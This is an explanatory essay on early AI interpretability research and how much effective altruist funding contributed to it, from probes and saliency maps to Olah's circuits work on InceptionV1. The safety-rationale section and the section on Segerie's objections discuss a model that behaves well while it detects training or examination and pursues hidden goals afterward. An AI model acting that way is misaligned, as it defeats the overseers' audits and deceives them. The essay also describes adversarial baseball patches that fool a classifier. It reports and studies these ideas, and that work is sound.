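# Early AI interpretability research linked to effective altruism, and what it contributed

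## Neural networks and how people read them before 2017

Effective altruists, who try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, have listed the foundations of AI interpretability among their movement's achievements. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond just recording its outputs. It is needed because engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure but do not write the rules that the trained network follows. Those rules are contained in a large set of numbers, and working out what the numbers mean is a separate research problem.

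### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Many networks then apply a step called ReLU, which changes a negative total to zero. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel, and a deep network stacks layers so that the activations of one become the inputs of the next.

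For example, suppose a network has two inputs, one layer of two neurons (A and B) and a single output, and it receives the inputs 1 and 2. Neuron A has weights 0.5 and 1 and a bias of −1, so its activation is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5. Neuron B has weights 1 and −1 and no bias, so its total is 1 − 2 = −1, which becomes an activation of 0. The layer's activations form the vector (1.5, 0). The output multiplies A's activation by 2 and B's by 3 and adds the results, which gives 3.

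If the right answer is 4, the squared error is 1, and training changes the weights to reduce it. A small increase in the weight from A to the output raises the output by 1.5 times as much, so the slope of the error with respect to this weight is 2 × (3 − 4) × 1.5 = −3. Changing the weight by one tenth of the slope, in the direction that reduces the error, moves it from 2 to 2.3. The output rises to 3.45 and the squared error falls to about 0.30. The weight from B stays at 3 because B's activation was zero, so changing that weight would not affect the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights of a network with many layers in this way until its outputs are close to the desired ones.

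### Directions in activation space

A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed vector, also a thousand numbers long. How far the activations point along a direction is measured by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the activations (1.5, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 1.5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.9. A network can represent a property of its input, called a feature, along any direction, so a feature doesn't need its own neuron.

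Word vectors are the easiest example of a direction with a meaning. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for one word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, learned these vectors by training simple models to predict a word from its neighbours in a text, or the neighbours from the word. With well-trained vectors, subtracting the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest" and adding the one for "small" gives a vector whose closest word is "smallest". The subtraction leaves roughly the difference in meaning between "biggest" and "big", a direction for superlatives that also works for "small". The same arithmetic connects countries with their capitals.

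The effect is real but less exact than its fame suggests. Mikolov and colleagues assembled 19,544 such questions and counted an answer as right only if the closest word matched exactly. In a comparison using vectors of 640 numbers, the model that did better on questions of meaning got 55% of those right and 59% of the questions of grammar. They also excluded each question's own three words from the search; otherwise the closest word could have been one of them.

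### How a transformer processes text

Most large language models since 2017 are transformers, which combine all of these parts. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes how much weight to give every position up to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current position's stream. The layer's feed-forward part, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), then processes each position separately, with neurons much like A and B above. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the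 vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives " Paris" a high logit.

### What researchers had already found

People were studying the insides of neural networks long before transformers, and well before effective altruism was named. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, begins its account of learned representations with *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986). In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Learning a new fact about one concept also changes how the network treats concepts with similar patterns, so it generalises automatically. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenter had to choose suitably similar patterns. Hinton's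 network learned its own patterns from the family trees of an English and an Italian family, and some of its units encoded features that people could interpret.

Image classifiers came next. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Only first-layer filters are easy to inspect, because they act directly on pixels. To interpret the deeper ones, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked backwards from a single activation. They set all others in its layer to zero and passed the result down through reversed versions of the network's operations until they had an image. Second-layer features responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, third-layer features to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer features to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer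 features to whole objects. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background. The reconstructions also exposed flaws in the first two layers of a leading classifier, and fixing these improved its accuracy.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) found comparable structure in networks for text. These networks read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward in a set of cells. After training on *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux kernel, some cells had easily recognisable functions. One cell's activation started high at the beginning of each line and fell until the line break, in effect counting the line's length. Others switched on inside quotation marks or became more active as the code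 was indented further. One quotation cell kept track over about 230 characters, although training could pick up dependencies of only up to 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspected that such cells form on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. These examples were hand-picked, and later researchers also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced a more systematic tool. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes, which can only weigh and add activations, at different depths of a 50-layer image classifier and had each predict which of 1,000 classes a picture belonged to. The error was 99% at the raw input and fell almost without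 interruption to 31% at the last block of layers.

That result is possible because a layer can make information about the picture easier to extract, even though it cannot add information that its input lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a picture of a lion with the bytes of its image file, printed as a page of code. The bytes hold at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to run. They also used probes to diagnose a fault in a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. They found that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, even though its weights were not zero.

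All of this work came out of ordinary academic and industrial research. Zeiler and Fergus worked at New York University, Karpathy and his co-authors at Stanford, and Mikolov's team at Google. Alain and Bengio thank several Canadian and Quebec research funders in their paper.

### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not whether the model uses it. In the toy network above, neuron B is active exactly when the first input is larger than the second. If the weight from B to the output were 0 instead of 3, a probe on the layer could still detect without error whether the first input is larger, but B would have no effect on the output.

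Real networks produce milder versions of this. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The strongest fifth-layer feature responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

A second problem is that a probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task on its own from whatever information the activations supply. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe does this. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and with the standard task of labelling words by part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout.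 Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, which is the usual measure, but the flexible probe can learn nearly any labelling, so its high score is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The same problem affects comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer beat its second on the real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, with a gap of 31.4 points between real and random scores compared with 26.0 for the first. A linear probe reached 96.3% on the real tags even when applied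 to an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged the control task. It tested a method that puts the probing question to the language model through a prompt, and the method reached 74.48% on random tags. The method ranked worst among the probes compared by selectivity, but best on another test in the same paper. The paper attributed the conflict to the control task's assumption that random labels cannot already be in the representation. The objection has force because a tag that depends only on the word can be recovered from any activations that preserve the word's identity. Researchers still use the check in 2026, and they choose how to assign the random labels based on the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned random labels by position in a chain of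 reasoning, because position alone could have given its probes a good score.

None of this shows whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The probe on neuron B detects information that is in the activations, but no control task would reveal that the output does not depend on it. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

### Saliency maps and a new name

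In image classification, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe as the dominant method of the time in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Researchers refined this method in many ways to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for instance, discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

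Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the cleaner saliency maps depended on the network at all. They first replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until no trained weights remained. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it had to memorise without learning any real relation between picture and class. A map that explains what a network learned should change substantially in both tests. The maps from plain gradients did, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomised.

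Some methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values were no longer related to those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses no model or training, gave strikingly similar images, so much of what looked like an explanation of the network came from the picture itself. They could explain the similarity for a network with one layer. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same across a uniform patch and differs at an edge, so edges show up even with a random filter.

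The findings about particular methods proved less firm than the warning against judging saliency maps by eye. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images used. On constructed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" arose amid scepticism about saliency methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. Olah has confirmed that the term was meant to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. A circuit is a set of parts of a network, and the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. Olah and colleagues,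 by then at Anthropic, later compared the work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. The distinction from saliency methods did not last, as many researchers now apply the term to any study of a model's internals, and the field now uses gradient-based attribution itself.

The name also spread from work on images to work on language, where the approach was less clearly new. Researchers in language processing had been probing networks, studying single neurons and sometimes intervening on them since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the new approach "crucial and novel within computer vision", but they see it as a direct continuation of existing work in language processing.

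## The claim of effective altruist support and the funding record

The claim that effective altruism helped to found interpretability comes from one entry on AI, "the foundations of AI interpretability", in a list of the movement's achievements. The blogger Scott Alexander published the list in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), a reply to the movement's critics. In November 2023 those critics were pointing to Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in a fraud, and to the board members close to the movement who had just tried to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

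Alexander's loose rule for inclusion was that effective altruists "either provided the funding or did the work", and Alexander admits to "slightly conflating" them with rationalists and with people who expect AI to end in disaster. Alexander supports the interpretability entry with a footnote, but doesn't say there who paid for the research. In the footnote, Alexander recognises four members of Anthropic's interpretability team as effective altruists, including its leader, Chris Olah, and thinks the company's safety team is "pretty EA focused".

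This is weak evidence for a claim about foundations. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and by then Olah had been trying to understand neural networks for about eight years, first at Google and then at OpenAI. Elsewhere in the list, Alexander halves the total for hens moved out of cages because some of the organisations involved had no tie to the movement. He makes no such deduction for interpretability, although much of the groundwork came from universities and companies that also had no tie to it.

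### Olah, Anthropic's founders and the movement

Olah described his career in a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, published as *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. In 2012 or 2013 he was living on a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to pursue their own projects, and writing design software for 3D printers. A friend, Dario Amodei, was giving part of his graduate student stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell and had got to know its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. Over dinner, Karnofsky told Olah that the printer project didn't seem valuable but would teach him useful skills.

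Wiblin asked Olah whether Karnofsky had also steered him towards machine learning, and Olah replied, "No, not at all". His interest came partly from a seminar series that Michael Nielsen ran in Toronto while writing a textbook on neural networks. He stayed interested because the networks did things that nobody knew how to program or could explain. Olah said he cared about this for safety reasons but also just wanted to know the answer.

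He did hold some of the movement's ideas early on. At Google he tried to have a few conversations about effective altruism, and he thinks his colleagues "were just confused by me". He also said that unusual values can affect research, since someone who cares about safety may work on a problem that the rest of the field undervalues. But he said an unusual insight can have the same effect, and he attributed much of his own choice of problem to one such insight, his belief that people could understand neural networks with enough effort.

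Anthropic's leaders have kept more distance from the label. Alexander couldn't tell whether Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, was an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. She later compared her position to sharing parts of a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

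The personal ties are still close. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with the movement, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). All seven co-founders, including Olah, have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's stock market filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Dario Amodei has justified the pledge by citing the danger of concentrated wealth. Relations had soured by November 2026, when Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

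Counts of effective altruists at Anthropic vary a good deal depending on the year and who is counting, but the funding is easier to establish.

### Grants, general support and investments

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began supporting work on AI safety in 2015. Its leaders Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few other philanthropists were active in the field and that it was unclear which interventions would help. The organisation therefore backed academic research, new institutions and training, and supported grantees who disagreed with one another about the risks.

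In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made two grants, one of $30 million and one of $25,000, to places that later mattered for interpretability. The smaller grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017), went towards a $125,000 endowment for a prize for clear explanations of machine learning. Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, and DeepMind supplied the rest. Distill was also the name of the online journal that later published the first articles on circuits.

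Open Philanthropy estimated a 60% chance that the prize would run equally well without its money, a 30% chance that it would run less well, and a 10% chance that it would not happen. But it expected its help with administration to matter. It hoped to encourage a culture of understanding how these systems work and to meet researchers who could think clearly about AI risk. Better interpretability was a possible benefit, but "not a major consideration". Olah later came to doubt the thinking behind the journal. He told Wiblin that few people wrote such explanations more because the work is very hard than because it lacked rewards, and that the people who do it are already strongly motivated.

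The large grant was $30 million to OpenAI, paid over three years as general support. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI* (2017) that its case for the grant "hinges on" a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

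Olah moved to OpenAI during the grant period and founded the Clarity team, which did the circuits work. Some of the $30 million may have helped pay for this work, but unrestricted money can't be traced to one team, and OpenAI had other large sources of income. As a board member, Karnofsky planned to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and high-quality basic research. Interpretability fits under both alignment and basic research, though Open Philanthropy did not name it as an aim. Olah says he moved because he wanted to build a research group around his particular vision of interpretability, and he and his managers at Google agreed that Google was probably not the best place to do so.

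Anthropic's early money came from investors, who received shares in the company. Alexander names Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, along with Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who donates heavily to AI safety. Tallinn led the first round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. These investments are the strongest financial link between the movement and Olah's later work, because they helped create the company that employed the team. But the investors were backing a developer of large language models, and interpretability was only one part of its research.

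Other funding supported safety research more directly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose work included interpretability, received about $20 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and 2022. The MATS programme pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months. According to Open Philanthropy, one grant of $709,567 paid for an extension that let up to ten mentors and scholars continue. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from effective altruists and makes mostly small grants, often to individuals. For a young researcher without a university post or a company salary, a few months' pay could decide whether a project happened. The case that the movement's money made a difference is probably stronger here than at OpenAI, though the sums are much smaller.

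The movement also helped advertise the field. In its notes for another interview with Olah, 80,000 Hours told listeners that by looking inside networks "we can potentially foresee future failures and prevent them before they happen".

### The 2021 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy first asked for interpretability research on a larger scale in October 2021. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call for proposals, offered up to $1 million over two years for projects in any of four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Anyone could apply, including people outside universities and companies.

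Olah wrote the text of *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published on his behalf. He asked for work that would translate a network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand. He preferred a rigorous account of one small part to a looser account of a whole model. The methods had to work on standard networks, be able to find computations that nobody had anticipated, and have some prospect of scaling up. Olah therefore helped decide what research effective altruist money should fund, even where it went to other people's laboratories.

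The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) originally reported a total of $14,459,002 across all areas. The interpretability recipients were David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. The first four were at universities, and the other two were listed without an institution. A Kevin Wang, probably the same person, was first author of Redwood's study of how a language model predicts the right name.

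Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), as updated in May 2025, puts the total at $16,604,737. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pay for the grants. The updated list no longer includes MacDiarmid and Wang, and adds Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel.

Neither version breaks the total down by area. In both, six of the 24 recipients are in the interpretability group, so an even split of the later total would give that group about $4 million. The default limit of $1 million per project suggests a maximum of about $6 million. Crediting the whole $16.6 million to interpretability overstates its funding by a factor of perhaps three or four.

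Several later grants were explicitly for interpretability. Bau received a further $562,128 over two years for research on large language models. Open Philanthropy gave Harvard $1 million over two years for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who planned to study whether language models form internal models of their users and themselves. It also records a grant of $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger for research, teaching materials and a mentoring programme. Together with the estimated share of the 2022 awards, these grants total about $6.5 million, less than a quarter of the general support for OpenAI.

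Most of these grants also came after the field had begun. Google was the most important early backer outside the movement. It employed Olah for more than five years, including a two-year internship that Dean offered him after a talk. Google Brain then had about 30 people, and Olah was free to spend most of his time studying what networks were doing. The DeepDream images of 2015, which brought the subject to a wide public, began with a discovery by his Google colleague Alex Mordvintsev. Anthropic no longer depends on its first investors. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua, so customers now help fund its interpretability research.

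### Why people worried about catastrophe wanted this research

In the call for proposals, Olah acknowledged that nobody in 2021 fully understood any non-trivial neural network. His reason for funding interpretability research anyway was that developers can test for a problem, and correct it with human feedback, only if they think to look for it.

The worst case is a model that behaves well because it detects that it is in training. Such a model might pursue different goals once it detected that training was over, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would pass them. Programmers find hidden faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code. Olah proposed making something similar possible for neural networks, so that auditors could inspect a model's computation as well as its behaviour.

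His example was CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Researchers found neurons in it that responded to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other personal characteristics, and could see questionable uses of some of them. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Most research on bias covered only a few categories, such as race and gender, so examining the neurons found things that standard tests might have missed. This is a fair demonstration of the principle, but a stereotyped association is much easier to recognise than a concealed goal.

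Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had described an earlier form of the argument in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In this version, the developer of a very capable system has auditors examine its internals before release. If they find a serious problem, the developer can start again, so interpretability provides a second chance when training methods fail. Hubinger also reported Olah's guess that simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones use confused concepts that are hard to interpret, and still stronger ones might use clearer, more human concepts, at least until they become so capable that their concepts are alien to us.

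If that guess is wrong and the difficulty keeps growing, audits will fail on the models where they matter most. The largest circuit that anyone had reverse engineered by 2021 had only about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, made the task even harder. If a neuron for "female" excited one for "nurse" and inhibited one for "doctor", an auditor would probably call that bias. But Olah pointed out that the connection's meaning is much less clear if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars and waterfalls.

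### Segerie's objections

The most thorough criticism of this reasoning came from within the AI safety community. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began as a response to a list of such theories by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Segerie examined the ways the research was supposed to reduce the risk from AI and found nearly all of them weak.

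Segerie thought auditing for deception was not feasible. There may be no "deception circuit" to find, because a model could be harmless when examined and become deceptive only through its interaction with the world. Even a complete list of a model's features would not show whether it was deceptive, since harmless parts can combine into something dangerous and researchers can mislabel features. If a model did deceive people in a recognisable way, experiments on its behaviour might reveal the deception sooner and with fewer resources.

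Segerie also argued that the research could do harm. A better understanding of networks might help developers build more powerful ones, and attractive explanations might give companies and regulators a false sense of control. He thought too many junior safety researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work, a trend that effective altruist training programmes and small grants had helped create by bringing newcomers into the field. He did accept that the subject is fascinating enough to draw capable people into safety.

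The objection about deception is stronger against using an audit to certify that a model has no dangerous goals than against using one to raise an alarm. Auditors would need to understand nearly all of the model correctly to certify it, but finding one thing that is clearly wrong is enough to raise an alarm. Christiano had made a related point in a 2021 comment on Olah's text, published with Bergal and Beckstead. He was most excited about work on small parts of models "without worrying too much about scalability", partly because it might provide convincing warnings of future risks.

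Nanda later conceded much of the stronger claim. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to provide highly reliable safeguards, but that interpretability was still worth having as one of several layers of defence. This position seems more defensible, and is much more modest than the hope behind the 2021 call, which was to read a network as one reads code.

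### Two communities

Much of the research this money supported had a parallel elsewhere. In their history of the word "mechanistic", Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that studied the internals of language models and had limited contact with each other. The older group came from academic research on language processing, published at that field's conferences and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The newer group formed around Olah's work and online AI safety forums, and many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism or concern about AI risk.

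Saphra and Wiegreffe accuse the newer group of rediscovering what the older one already knew. The older group did have many earlier results, including work on word vectors and probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with much of the field's growth and with the enthusiasm that brought in new researchers. Both come from language processing, so they have some stake in the complaint, which makes the credit they give more persuasive.

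Publishing habits probably kept the groups apart. Olah told Wiblin that he liked the idea of sharing unfinished research openly, and much of the newer group's work appeared in blog posts and in the journal Distill. Some outsiders distrusted Distill because its editors published in it. Olah acknowledged that the small circle of people who made interactive papers like Distill's could look "incestuous and corrupt" from outside.

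The call for proposals also leaned towards the newer group. Olah asked for methods that did not assume which computations a network contained. Ordinary probes do not fit that description, because researchers choose in advance which property to look for.

The grants nevertheless reached the older group too. Belinkov, who is on the revised list of recipients, is one of that group's leading researchers and is known for using probes to study what language networks learn. All six people listed under interpretability work at universities, and several had been studying neural networks long before Open Philanthropy asked for proposals. Under Alexander's rule, their funded research counts as an achievement of effective altruism, whether or not they have ever had any other connection to the movement.

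## Features and circuits in an image classifier

Chris Olah's hope of reading neural networks like code came mostly from work on one image classifier, InceptionV1. This convolutional network from Google won the classification task of a leading computer vision competition in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories from a large collection called ImageNet. Between 2017 and 2021, Olah and a changing group of colleagues tried to work out what the network's neurons respond to and how the weights between them produce those responses.

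Google paid for the first part of this work. Google's *Feature Visualization* (2017) announced an article on drawing pictures of what each neuron detects, which it said built on the company's DeepDream work. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) introduced a follow-up on how those neurons affect what the network does. In March 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) presented a joint project between Google and OpenAI. The first article on circuits came out a year later, written by six people who were all at OpenAI. Olah had started trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, around the time he changed employers, so either company may have paid for his earliest attempts.

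Open Philanthropy's general grant to OpenAI overlapped with the later work. The acknowledgments in the 2017 article list colleagues, including Dario Amodei, and the makers of open-source software, but no outside funder.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method uses slopes, as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. Neuron A in the earlier toy network has weights 0.5 and 1 and a bias of −1, so its activation on the inputs 1 and 2 is 1.5. The activation's slope is 0.5 for the first input and 1 for the second. Raising each input by a tenth of its slope gives inputs of 1.05 and 2.1, which raise the activation to 1.625.

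To visualize a neuron deep inside InceptionV1, a program starts with an image of random noise and works backwards through the layers to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Researchers call this gradient ascent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

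An optimised picture contains only what raised the neuron's activation, so it helps to separate the causes of the activation from things that merely accompany them. Collecting the photographs that activate the neuron most would be simpler, but a photograph contains many things, and the one that matters may be in the background, like the grass that Zeiler and Fergus found.

Gradient ascent on its own produces noise and fine repeating patterns instead of legible pictures. These patterns excite the neuron strongly but never occur in real photographs. This seems to be partly because many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. The results resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

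Researchers therefore add constraints, known as regularisation. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but this also removes real edges. They can also shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to five degrees and resized them by up to 5%. A third option is to train a separate model of what photographs look like and search only among its outputs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the separate model.

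Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also had the program adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the image, from broad gradations to fine stripes, instead of adjusting single pixels. They rescaled the waves to carry equal energy. They separated the colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. The pictures formed faster and looked a lot better, but the researchers could not say for sure whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different pictures.

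A single optimised image can still mislead about what a neuron responds to. For one neuron, the image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the program made several images at once and also optimised them to differ from each other, some had no eyes and one curved upwards. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

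Single neurons were a reasonable place to start, but not necessarily the right unit to study. The same method can draw a picture for any direction in activation space, meaning any mixture of neurons. To Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single neurons did.

### Maps of a whole layer

InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons, and they work in combination. To get an overview, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) fed a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each, which gave a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each. An algorithm laid these out on a flat map with similar vectors close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and used feature visualisation to draw each average. They called the result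 an activation atlas. Across the atlas of a middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs on different kinds of ground, then to sand and water.

The atlas also revealed mistakes that a person could exploit. One cell that supported the answer "great white shark" looked like a baseball, apparently because red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and pink gums. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the answer changed to the intended class in about two cases out of five. Patches optimised by computer work much more reliably, but people designed these by looking inside the network and guessing which patches would cause errors.

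An atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs. It also hides how features combine, and atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare. To explain how one layer produces the next, researchers had to look at the weights.

### Three claims

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying neural networks neuron by neuron, based on three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, often single neurons. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

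They described all three claims as speculative and deliberately stated them strongly. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, two of which survived and one of which was badly wrong. Many researchers doubted even the claim about features. Some thought that image classifiers responded mainly to texture, or that neurons that seemed meaningful were merely correlated with something meaningful.

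Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to work more like a natural science. Claims about a whole network are hard to test, but a small circuit has few enough parts that an explanation of it can be proved wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

### Ten neurons for curves

The best-tested example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover most orientations. Curves are a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than the edges that everyone agrees these networks detect, and a computer can draw any number of them. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

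Optimised pictures for these neurons always showed curves, even when the program rewarded variety. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then checked how one of the ten, neuron 379, responds to photographs. It is active in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve and curves facing the wrong way. Images that activated the neuron strongly reliably showed curves in its orientation. Those that activated it weakly tended to show curves that were flatter or slightly off in angle, and those that inhibited it most showed curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

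When Cammarata and colleagues rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as the next one's rose. Computer-drawn curves raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The colour and brightness of a drawn curve had little effect on activation. Sharp corners activated the neurons less than rounded ones.

The evidence is weaker for weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. Cammarata and colleagues estimated that curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the neuron's average output. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labelling had missed. In support, they drew the features in the previous layer that had activated the neuron, and many of these drawings contained subtle curves. Their explanation is plausible, but the drawings come from feature visualisation too, so they aren't a fully independent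 check. The neurons are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve may shift their activation by several standard deviations.

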